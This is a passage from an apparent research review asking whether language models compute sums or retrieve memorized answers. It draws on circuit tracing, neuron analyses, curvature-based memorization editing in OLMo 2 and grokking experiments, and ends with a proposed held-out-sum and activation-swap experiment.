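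The method also doesn't explain attention, so it can't show why attention brings information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, or how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition. This gap matters less for the arithmetic itself, which seems to happen mostly in the MLPs.

More seriously, the table of digit facts may exist only in the copy, not in Haiku. In a joint post with researchers from Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model. If Haiku adds positions on dials, as in the Clock algorithm, a transcoder could reproduce the results with separate features for pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. The graph would then show a lookup table that Haiku doesn't have.

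Ameisen and colleagues think their features and the dials may largely describe the same method. But they note that some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95, don't fit the dial description.

The copy may also take fewer steps than the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings were known, and found that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps with the same behaviour. The evidence that Haiku finds the size and the last digit separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that it looks up the digit in a table.

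### Replications in open models

The tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let other groups draw these graphs for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The closest replication for addition is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traced the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly instead of using an imperfect copy of the model.

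They gave the model all 10,000 sums and measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer. For each possible last digit, they then scored every neuron by the probability that it contributes more to a random sum ending in that digit than to a random sum that doesn't. A score of 0.5 means that the neuron doesn't distinguish the two groups of sums, and a score of 1 means that it distinguishes them perfectly. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995, and every other digit had a neuron that scored above 0.9.

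The neurons for the tens digit were less precise, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum instead. This fits the division in Haiku between an exact last digit and a rough size. But Arora and colleagues didn't look for neurons that respond to a particular pair of digits, such as 6 and 9, so they didn't test whether Llama stores digit facts.

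In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoder features with the neurons they are meant to replace. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for features that match the 28 neurons Feucht and colleagues had identified. Only the matching features strongly affected the answer, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider a weaker group of less closely matched features to be an artifact of training the transcoder.

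In Llama, the features that matter most correspond to neurons that respond periodically to the sum, which doesn't look much like a table of digit pairs. A similar comparison could show whether the feature for 6 and 9 corresponds to anything in Haiku's neurons, but only Anthropic can make it because Haiku's weights aren't public.

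## What happens to arithmetic when weights tied to memorization are removed

Merullo and colleagues, at the AI research company Goodfire, identified weights that OLMo 2 7B uses mainly to recite passages from its training text. Unlike the searches in the last two sections, theirs did not target arithmetic. They removed the weights and tested what the model could still do. Its arithmetic got much worse, which could mean that it had memorized the answers.

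### Flat and curved directions

Changing a trained model's weights slightly in some direction usually raises its prediction error, or loss. The curvature in that direction measures how quickly the loss rises. Changing the weights that store a single memorized passage raises the loss steeply on that passage but hardly affects it on other texts.

Suppose a small change to a model's weights in one direction raises the error by 10 units on one memorized passage and has no effect on 999 other texts. The same size of change in a second direction raises the error by 0.5 on all 1,000. On the memorized passage, the first direction has 20 times the effect of the second. But averaged over all the texts, the first raises the error by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the second, so the first is much flatter. Merullo and colleagues therefore looked for memorization in the directions that are flat on average.

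They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. Each MLP layer contains weight matrices that turn an incoming vector into an outgoing one. We can divide such a matrix into directions that each link one input pattern *j* to one output pattern *i*:

curvature of direction (*i*, *j*) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

Here μⱼ is the average squared strength of the input pattern across the text, and λᵢ is the average squared effect of the output pattern on the error. A direction is flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output pattern seldom affects the prediction.

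The researchers first checked that memorized passages activate the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text does. At layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23% more strongly, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

### What the edited model could still do

The researchers then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. They kept just enough of the most curved directions to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. Because the directions they kept are more curved than average, the edit must have removed at least 40% of the directions in each matrix, and probably far more. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold by trying many combinations on memorized passages.

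| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Example | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 → 81.2 |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99 | Quiz questions with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 → 72.0 |
| Recalled facts | 74–86 | Quiz questions without a source | 78.0 → 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 | GSM8K word problems | 67.5 → 44.7 |
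| Memorized passages | 3–16 | Continuing a passage of training text | 99.9 → 3.4 |

The mathematics tests included two-digit additions and subtractions, for which the prompt gave only five worked examples. The edited model must have got at least a quarter of these wrong. On a separate set of multi-step calculations, its accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a larger relative loss than on any of the tests in the table except the memorized passages. On a difficult exam covering many subjects, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

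Recitation looks far more fragile than arithmetic in the table, partly because its answers are longer. The model had to reproduce 48 tokens of training text exactly. If it got each one right 93% of the time, it would complete only about 3% of the passages. The other memorized texts, famous quotations, required eight tokens, and 80% accuracy per token would give about 17%, close to the actual 16%. A two-digit sum needs only one token. Per-token accuracy may therefore have fallen at least as much for arithmetic as for recitation, though many tokens in a passage are easy to guess without remembering it.

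In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) recomputed 13 published rankings of which abilities damaged models lose first. Nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks with the same answer format.

A rival method, BalancedSubnet, harmed arithmetic much less. It learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails to complete a given list of memorized passages. Afterward, OLMo completed only 6% of a separate set of passages from the same source but still got 61.0% of the GSM8K problems and 27.2% of the multi-step calculations right. So a model can lose much of its ability to recite without losing much arithmetic. However, OLMo still completed 60% of the quotations, and it often answered a memorized prompt by repeating one word, such as "measure", so BalancedSubnet may have disrupted the output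 without removing the memories.

### The sheep problem

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The question is how many sheep they have together. Both the original model and the edited model calculated that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the total as 260, but the edited model gave 220.

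Each total is a single token in OLMo 2, so the original and edited models each produced their total in one forward pass. The edit left the written reasoning intact but caused an error in a direct calculation. Merullo and colleagues note that some of the edited model's other answers differed more from the original model's.

The edited model also did two direct calculations correctly, including 4 × 20 = 80, but it failed on 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. This could be because training text must contain the first equation far more often, but the failed sum is also harder because it has three numbers. When Wang and Bagci damaged models in various ways, each extra number in a sum made it more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could compare.

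The wrong total is about the right size and correctly ends in zero, as might happen if the model combines partial facts and has lost one of them. But the final zero is weak evidence of this, because every number in the sum is a multiple of ten.

### Two explanations for the damage

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need directions that are useful for little else. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, leans toward a mixture of the two, suggesting that the model has learned a rule for sums like 30+60 and that this rule uses some of the same parts of the model as reciting memorized passages does.

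The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because curvature measures how much a direction matters across the text, not what it does. If only one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a mechanism that could add any two numbers would look flat even if every sum depended on it, because it would matter only for those tokens. A stored fact about 6 and 9 would look flatter still, and an entry for 36+59 even flatter, so the edit could have removed any of the three.

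Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which shows that a mechanism can be narrow without being a table of sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls this mechanism "general-purpose". Nobody has shown that OLMo 2 adds in the same way, but if it does, removing flat directions from its weights could easily remove part of the mechanism.

The closest follow-up supports both the method and this worry about it. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated the curvature within each layer exactly, which is feasible only for small models. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier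 was nearly as accurate as it could be on ordinary pictures but got less than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image.

Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model that has both useful inputs and inputs that only help it memorize wrong labels. If a useful input varies too little, its direction mixes with the memorized noise, and removing the flat directions discards both. Something similar could happen to addition if sums are rare enough in the text, though the researchers didn't test language models on arithmetic.

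Rules and memorized examples can also share the same neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, giving them wrong answers for up to 80% of the training sums. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% wrong answers, the reduced network got nearly all unseen sums right, so it had learned the rule despite the false answers. Separating the rule from the memorized answers by sorting whole neurons worked less well.

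Recitation may even depend on the mechanisms for calculation. The small model that Du and colleagues trained on false sums still went through the steps of addition before it gave a memorized false answer. Arithmetic and recitation could therefore fail together because sums are stored like passages, because recalling some memorized answers involves calculation, or because the two rely on unrelated, narrow mechanisms.

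Another possibility is that the edit came too late in the network to affect how OLMo finds its answers. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, probes could read the answer from layer 16 onward. If OLMo is similar, removing directions in layers 23 to 25 may mostly disrupt how it turns a finished result into the right token. Researchers could check this by probing for the answer at layer 22, where the edited and original models have identical activations for the same prompt. If the answer is already there, the damage to arithmetic is not evidence about whether OLMo calculated or retrieved it.

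### Damage that has nothing to do with memorization

Arithmetic may simply be easy to disrupt. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from several models, regardless of what the layer stored. They then gave the models 200 short problems such as (7+5)−6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct caused a large drop in accuracy, whereas losing a layer did little harm to the model's ability to summarize articles.

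Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or silencing neurons, and three were standard compression methods. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The best predictor of this order was how far the undamaged model scored the right answer above the highest-scoring wrong one. A task that fails early under Merullo and colleagues' edit might therefore fail early under any other damage too.

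This probably isn't the whole explanation. General damage tends to affect the least secure abilities first, but OLMo 2 7B makes few mistakes on short additions and many on logic puzzles. The edit harmed its arithmetic but had little effect on its performance on most of the logic puzzles. On puzzles about the order of three objects, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.8%. But accuracy is only a rough measure of how secure an ability is, and the published results compare the edit with BalancedSubnet but not with the removal of random directions from the same layers, which would show how much of the harm comes from choosing flat directions.

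### Whether common sums survive better

The edit seems to remove rare facts first. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common relations but fell by 78% of its original value on company executives. This would make sense if common facts help to predict many texts, because their directions would then be more curved and the edit would be more likely to keep them. The frequency ranking is rough, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training text and uses a measure that only partly follows frequency.

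The same comparison for sums would help to separate the two explanations, but no one seems to have published it. Researchers could count how often each two-digit sum appears in OLMo 2's training text and see which sums the edited model still gets right. If the model retrieves whole sums, the edit should reduce accuracy least on the common ones. If it uses one mechanism for all sums, a sum's frequency should matter little after controlling for its difficulty.

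Wang and Bagci's work on facts is a good model for a similar study of sums. They counted how often each capital city's name appears with its country's in a large public collection of training text. Among capitals that a model knew before it was damaged, the more common pairs survived longer, with a median correlation of 0.42. This happened under all seven kinds of damage, including the random ones. A similar result for sums would therefore be evidence about how the model stores them, but not about whether the edit singles out memorized material.

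As a control, they asked the models to look up codes given in the prompt, which requires no stored answer. The correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival on this task was only 0.08. An arithmetic version of the test could include prompts that only require the model to copy a number.

In their results, the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether a fact survived even when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when they held the capital's constant. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually gave a more common one. A damaged model may likewise tend to answer sums with common numbers, so researchers would have to compare sums whose answers are equally common but whose full equations differ in frequency.

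Another test would change the text used to measure curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier with some wrong labels, they separated memorized examples from the rest much better when they calculated curvature only on correctly labelled pictures. For OLMo, researchers could measure curvature on a text of all 10,000 two-digit sums. A mechanism that every sum uses would be highly curved, so the edit should spare it. An entry for 36+59 would matter for only one sum in 10,000, so the edit should still remove it. A stored fact about the last digits 6 and 9 would fall in between, since it helps with one sum in 50.

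## Training on some sums and testing on the rest

The most direct way to test whether a model retrieves whole sums from memory is to train it on some sums and test it on the rest. If it gets most of the sums left out of training right, it must be using some other method. This test doesn't require interpreting the model's activations or weights.

The conclusion depends on how thoroughly researchers withhold the test sums. A model that has learned 59+36 may also know 36+59, and results in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* suggest that such leaks matter a lot. The paper fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 2 7B on additions, subtractions and multiplications. The model got 49.9% of the withheld multiplications right, but only 14.8% of those whose reversed form was also missing from the fine-tuning data. Ordinary text contains sums in many other forms too, so most of these experiments use small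 models trained from scratch, which gives researchers control over all of the training data.

### Memorizing first and adding later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a small network can memorize its training examples, do no better than chance on withheld ones, and then learn to answer those too after much more training on the same examples. They called this delayed improvement grokking. Networks given fewer training examples took longer to learn the withheld ones.

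*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied what changes inside such a network, using addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 60+70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 past a full turn. A one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 sums, and tested on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, while its accuracy on the withheld sums stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Reversed pairs can't explain the rise, because only about 30% of the withheld sums had their reversed form in training.

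The finished network uses a version of the Clock algorithm with five dials. The score it gives each possible answer *c* is close to a weighted sum of five waves:

score of *c* ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

All five waves peak at the right answer. If every weight αₖ were 1, the scores for 60+70 would be 5 for the answer 17 and about −2 for 18.

The researchers used these five frequencies to track the rule and the memorized answers separately during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's prediction error when they keep only the five frequencies in its output, so it falls as the rule develops. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training sums when they remove only those frequencies. Memorized answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies, so excluded loss is low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the rule.

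| Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Accuracy on withheld sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Rises to nearly 100% |

Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network contained both the memorized answers and a developing rule, but its accuracy on withheld sums did not reflect this. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never learned the rule. With enough training sums, accuracy on withheld sums rose without the delay.

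*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes an explanation by Varma and others in which the two mechanisms compete. Memorizing requires larger weights for each additional sum, while a rule needs weights of the same size however many sums it covers, so weight decay favors the rule once there are enough sums. From this, they correctly predicted that a network can return to memorizing if researchers continue training it on too few sums.

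The number of different integers in the training set also mattered in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026). When there were few, accuracy on withheld examples rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps after the model had fitted its training data. When there were many, accuracy on the training and withheld examples rose at about the same time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Grokking*, observed grokking in a larger network, a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97.

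In the experiments above, each sum could appear in only one form. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, so the same sum could appear in several forms. They removed about 30% of the pairs from training in every form. If they withheld 1+3, for instance, the model also never saw c+3 with c=1, or 1+c with c=3. It still got 99.4% of the withheld cases right. Many of the withheld pairs probably had their reversed form, such as 3+1, in training. But even if all the errors fell on the roughly 30% that did not, the model would still have got about 98% of those right. In separate runs, it could answer the withheld pairs only when at least a quarter of all the pairs were in training.

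### Leaving out blocks, numbers and digits

When researchers withhold sums at random, each missing sum has close neighbors in the training data. A model that has learned 36+58=94 and 36+60=96 could interpolate between them to get 36+59=95. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023) made this harder by using binary numbers, in which neighboring sums can differ in every digit. For example, in eight binary digits, 63+64 is 01111111 and 64+64 is 10000000.

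A model with about 700,000 parameters trained on three quarters of the 16,384 pairs of numbers from 0 to 127. It learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the data and multiplication in about 250, and it improved on the withheld problems at the same pace as on the training problems. In a control run, the additions had random answers, so the model could only memorize them. After 1,000 passes, it answered 87.8% of the training problems correctly and none of the withheld ones. For this model, memorizing an answer for each pair was much harder than learning to add.

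Maltoni and Ferrara then withheld two kinds of block instead of random pairs, each again a quarter of the total:

| Withheld problems | Addition (%) | Multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 100 | 98.9 |
| The pairs whose digits are most similar to 1010101 and 0101010 | 100 | 97.5 |
| All pairs in which both numbers are from 32 to 95 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

They conclude that the model converts the digits into values, estimates the result from those values much as a statistical regression does, and converts it back into digits. This would explain why a gap in the values did more harm than a gap in the digit patterns.

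But partial facts about digits could produce the same result. In seven-digit binary, every number from 32 to 95 starts with 01 or 10, so no training sum had two operands that both started this way. If the model had learned facts about the first two digits of both operands, it would lack the ones it needed for this block. Adding column by column would still work, because the training data included every combination of digits within a column. So the model probably wasn't using a perfect version of that method, although it got over 90% of the block right.

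*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) went further by withholding entire numbers. An addition table is so regular that one can fill in a missing entry from three others:

36+59 = (36+58) + (35+59) − (35+58) = 94 + 94 − 93 = 95

A standard algorithm that exploits this regularity can complete the whole two-digit table from about 1,500 random sums. A small GPT-style model needed about the same number. But the algorithm can't fill in sums with a number that never appears in the known sums, because it has no information about that number's row. The researchers left out 500 of the 1,000 numbers with up to three digits, and a model that wrote its answers units first got 100% of the sums with those numbers right. The model reads numbers digit by digit, so it could learn about a missing number's digits from other numbers.

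They then withheld all numbers with a 5 in one particular place from each run's training data. The table shows the results for the model that writes the units first.

| Place where 5 never appeared | Accuracy on sums with a 5 there (%) | Accuracy on the same kind of sum with nothing withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 66.0 | 99.9 |
| Tens | 94.2 | 99.95 |
| Hundreds | 85.5 | 100 |

This test comes closer to separating partial facts from a general procedure than withholding pairs does. If the model had learned separate digit facts for each column, it would have had none for 5 in the units column and should have failed on most of these sums. If it had applied one rule to a digit's value in any column, its accuracy should have barely dropped. The 66% lies in between, so the model seems to transfer some of what it learned about 5 in other columns to the units column.

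### Memorized errors that hide a rule

In Nanda's network, the memorized answers eventually disappeared. Memorized answers can't disappear from a network that has to reproduce false sums in its training data. Liu and Lu trained such networks, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. The training set covered half of all pairs, so at 80% only about 1,280 correct sums remained, a tenth of the full table.

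Networks with enough neurons learned the false answers, slightly faster than the true ones. At 80%, they did badly on withheld sums, and their use of the rule became visible only when the researchers kept just the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The part they removed still reproduced many of the false answers but was of little use on withheld sums. In another test, they changed the function that determines how strongly each neuron responds, without retraining the network. Accuracy on the withheld sums stayed the same or improved, and the network stopped giving some of the false answers it had learned.

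A network can therefore contain a rule for a withheld sum and still get the sum wrong. Ordinary training text contains nothing like this many random false answers, but the result still makes failure on withheld sums harder to interpret than success.

### Sums mixed into web text

Language models learn arithmetic from a small part of a very large amount of text, which is quite different from training on a table of sums. The pretraining runs in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* are closer to how language models learn. Models with 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters trained on web text, with one or four sums added after each stretch. The added sums excluded every test sum in both orders (*a* + *b* and *b* + *a*).

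Training on 300 million tokens includes about 590,000 sums at one per stretch, or 2.3 million at four per stretch. There are a million possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The table shows the results for the smallest model, averaged over eight runs. For the second row, the researchers also pushed the model's representations of numbers toward a helix early in training, but only for numbers in the web pages, not those in the sums.

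| Training | Accuracy on withheld sums (%) | Accuracy when both operands have three digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 590,000 sums | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| 590,000 sums, with the push toward a helix | 95.5 | 79.2 |
| 2.3 million sums | 93.9 | 76.6 |

The models in the last two rows can't be using whole-sum retrieval to answer the withheld sums. A few of these sums may have appeared in the web pages, but the model in the first row was trained on the same kind of pages and gained little from them. The second row also shows that 590,000 sums contained enough information to learn addition, so the model in the first row seems to have lacked a good representation of the numbers.

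More parameters didn't make up for fewer sums. None of the eight runs with a 505-million-parameter model and 590,000 sums reached 90%, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate. Every run with the smallest model reached 90% when trained on four times as much text, which brought the number of sums back to 2.3 million.

The result can also depend on how researchers present the withheld sums. In training, each sum followed about 500 tokens of text. When the researchers gave the model withheld sums on their own, its accuracy was low and erratic, even if it solved the same sums almost perfectly after a passage of text.

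In another experiment, they fine-tuned a version of OLMo 2 7B that had been trained on only 9 billion tokens. The training set contained 7,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 999, or 0.7% of the table. The model learned every training sum but got only 0.8% of the withheld sums right. Answering each withheld sum with the answer to the most similar training sum would have scored 6.1%. This is about as clear a case of whole-sum retrieval as any in the literature.

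The same version of the model did far better after fine-tuning on 7,000 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, eventually reaching about 95% accuracy on the withheld pairs. Most of those pairs must have appeared in the training set in reverse order, which made the test easier, but the share of pairs the model has seen evidently matters a great deal.

The push toward a helix also changed the results for larger numbers. OLMo 2 writes a sum such as 1,234 as two tokens, 123 and 4. After the push, it got 51.0% of the withheld sums of 1,000 or more right, but only 6.3% of the smaller ones, which it writes as a single token. The researchers found that it had learned a rule for the last digit that worked on new pairs. Its leading digits were right about as often as those of the most similar training sum, so one answer can combine a rule with something close to a lookup.

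### A model that has never added zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether a model could work out for itself how to use zero. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 problems with two to four one-digit numbers, such as 4+9−8+8=13. They withheld every problem in which 0 was an operand or the whole answer, but 0 still appeared as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. They had first trained some of the models on English web text with arithmetic and nearly all numerals removed.

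None of the models learned to solve the withheld problems, however long the training lasted. Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B had already seen zeros in pretraining, so the researchers gave them new tokens for all the digits and signs, but they failed too. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, the model that had learned English got over 60% of the withheld problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. Models that had not learned English needed about twice as many to do as well.

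When Zeng and colleagues withheld the other digits in the same way, the models did best on middle digits such as 4 and 5 and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that a model can place a missing digit between its neighbors but can't extend the pattern past either end. This is supported by the embeddings, since those of withheld middle digits were similar to the embeddings of more digits than those of withheld end digits were.

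The failure with zero is weak evidence against a general procedure, because such a procedure needs the value of each operand and nothing in training showed the models the value of 0 as an operand. The results for 4 and 5 are more informative. Those digits never appeared as operands in training either, so the models must have learned something about their values from answers that contained them.

### From small models to large ones

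Researchers can rarely show that a short sum was absent from the web text used to train a large model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched OLMo 3's post-training data and found 76 of the 98 two-digit test sums, but almost none of the longer ones. To withhold 36+59 from a large model, developers would have to remove it in every form before pretraining, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

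A large model that gets random six-digit sums right has passed much the same test as the small models, but that doesn't show how it answers 36+59. Nanda's network contained both a rule and memorized answers at the same time, and a large model could likewise compute rare sums and retrieve common ones.

In the small experiments, models are more likely to learn a rule when they train on many different sums, the numbers are represented well, and training penalizes large weights. Training on web text meets these conditions only in part. Web text probably contains far more sums than any of these training sets, but they are a tiny share of the text, they come in many formats, and the easy ones recur much more often than the rest. Weight decay is also less likely to remove a table of two-digit sums from a model with billions of parameters, because the table is small and the model uses it often.

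A model may move from computing to retrieving. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model on written step-by-step solutions. The model first learned to follow the steps and later began to retrieve intermediate results without them, which is the opposite of the order in grokking.

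## Experiments that could tell computation from retrieval

Most published studies either withheld sums from training and checked the model's answers to them, or changed activations while a model answered sums that were probably in its training text. Doing both on the same model would distinguish the three accounts much better. Nobody seems to have done this, so the design below is a proposal, though nearly all its parts come from published work.

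Researchers would train a small language model from scratch on English text mixed with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They would first remove nearly all numerals from the English text, as Zeng and colleagues did, so that a date or price is unlikely to supply a sum left out of the training data. They would then train more copies that differ only in which sums are in their training data. Whenever researchers leave out a sum, they should also leave out the same sum with its two numbers swapped, and add others to keep the number of sums the same.

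### Withholding a sum or a digit fact

One copy of the model trains on data without 36+59 and 59+36. If the model retrieves whole sums, it should fail on these two but do as well as before on all other sums. If it combines partial facts, it should still answer 95, because sums like 46+19=65 supply the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. It should also answer 95 if it uses a general procedure.

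A model can get a single withheld sum right by luck, so researchers could withhold one sum for each of the 55 pairs of last digits in the same training run. This removes only 110 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders of each, and the rest still cover every single-digit addition fact.

Another copy trains without any of the 200 sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A model that depends on a stored fact about 6 and 9 should fail on all 200, typically with an answer close to the sum but with the wrong last digit, such as 93 or 96 when the sum is 95. A model with a general procedure should get them right. A model that adds column by column from memorized one-digit sums could also get them right if it uses the same digit facts in every column, because 63+94=157, which has 6 and 9 in the tens column, is still in its training data.

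| Change to the training data | Whole-sum retrieval | Combined partial facts | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one sum for each digit pair | Wrong on the withheld sums only | Right | Right |
| Withhold every sum ending in 6 and 9 | Wrong on all 200 | Wrong on all 200, mostly in the last digit | Right |
| Repeat 36+59 many times | Only this sum improves | Sums that share its parts improve too | All sums change about equally, if at all |

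The model could get the 200 sums right without having a general procedure, by finding the last digit from broader facts. For example, 36+59 is odd because it adds an even number and an odd number. Divided by 5, 36 leaves a remainder of 1 and 59 leaves 4, so their sum is a multiple of 5, and an odd multiple of 5 ends in 5. The model could learn the fact about remainders from sums like 31+54. To prevent that, researchers would have to withhold all 800 sums whose operands leave remainders of 1 and 4.

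### Repeating one sum

The experiment in the last row of the table starts with a version of the model saved partway through training, when it still gets many sums wrong. Researchers continue training one copy of it with 1,000 extra copies of 36+59=95 in varied sentences and another with 1,000 extra copies of something unrelated, then compare the two. Unlike the comparison of common and rare numbers in GPT-J, this changes how often a sum occurs without changing how hard it is.

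Repeated training on 36+59 can probably make almost any network store the sum, however it answered before, so an improvement confined to that sum is weak evidence of whole-sum retrieval. Improvement on 46+19 and 76+89 would be more informative, since they share only their last digits with 36+59. Researchers would also need to check that the model hasn't started to answer 95 more often, which would improve its performance on 40+55 too.

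### Changing a partial result in a withheld sum

Suppose that the copy trained without 36+59 still answers 95. Researchers could use distributed alignment search on familiar sums to find the directions for the last digit and for the carry, then apply the same directions to the withheld sum. As a source for the new values, they could use 21+32=53, which ends in 3 and has no carry. If the model writes each answer as one token, there are at least five possible results:

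| What the swap moves | Answer to 36+59 |
|---|---|
| The last digit | 93 |
| The carry | 85 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 55 |
| The whole answer | 53 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 95 |

Each possibility gives a different number, so a swap that moves the tens digit can't be mistaken for one that moves the carry, as probably happened in *MIB*. If the model adds column by column, swapping the last digit should give 93 and swapping the carry should give 85. If it works as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, the last-digit swap should still give 93, but no swap should give 85 by changing a carry, because the model doesn't have one.

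For a model like Haiku, researchers could swap the rough size of the sum instead. This requires a different example, because the number nearest to 53 that ends in 5 is 55, which is also the answer that swapping the tens digit would give. With 28+63=91 as the withheld sum and 24+34=58 as the source, swapping the size should give 61, the number nearest to 58 that ends in 1, while swapping the tens digit would give 51.

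The same swap is most useful in the copy trained without any sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. If that copy answers 95 and the last-digit swap changes the answer to 93, the model has found a last digit for a pair of digits it never trained on. A stored fact about 6 and 9 can't explain that, but stored facts about remainders could, so researchers would have to swap the remainders as well. If the model uses only the sum's approximate size, its remainder after division by 5 and whether it is odd, then changing "odd" to "even" should turn 95 into 90 or 100.

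A correct answer such as 95 doesn't show how the model reached it, because digit facts, remainders and interpolation from neighboring sums can all lead there. Swapping activations inside the model to change the answer to 93 is also inconclusive on a familiar sum, because the swap might only replace the 5 in a looked-up 95 with a 3. A sum withheld from training has no stored answer to alter. The model still has a finished answer in its late layers, however, so researchers should make the swap at a layer where a probe can't yet read the answer.

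The design also allows for a model that retrieves some sums and computes others, as Nanda's network could partway through training. If the swaps work on withheld sums but not on very common ones like 2+2, the model probably handles the two differently. Juan and colleagues used a measure that would suit this comparison when they reused directions learned from written sums on pictures of sums. Adapted to withheld sums, it would be:

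recovery = (success with directions from familiar sums − success with random directions) / (success with directions learned on withheld sums − success with random directions)

A value near 1 would mean that directions learned from familiar sums work as well on withheld sums as directions learned from withheld sums. Researchers should learn the second set on some withheld sums and test both sets on others. In the original study, recovery between text and pictures for the same operation averaged 53%, but it rose to 91% when its researchers rotated and rescaled the changes to fit. So a low value might mean only that the model represents the same quantity along different directions.

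### Mappings that do the work themselves

A successful swap can be misleading if the search that produced it was too flexible. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to map an activation to the coordinates that researchers swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, a mapping that can be any reversible function can match any network perfectly with any algorithm.

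One condition is that the activations keep all the information about the input. The activation for 36+59 then still identifies both numbers, so a complicated enough mapping could work out the carry itself and move the activation to a state that produces the required answer. Researchers would then be studying a calculation done by their own mapping.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with random weights on sentences that introduce two people and say that one gives the other something, where the model has to name the recipient. These models can't do the task, but the researchers' mappings still produced the predicted name every time.

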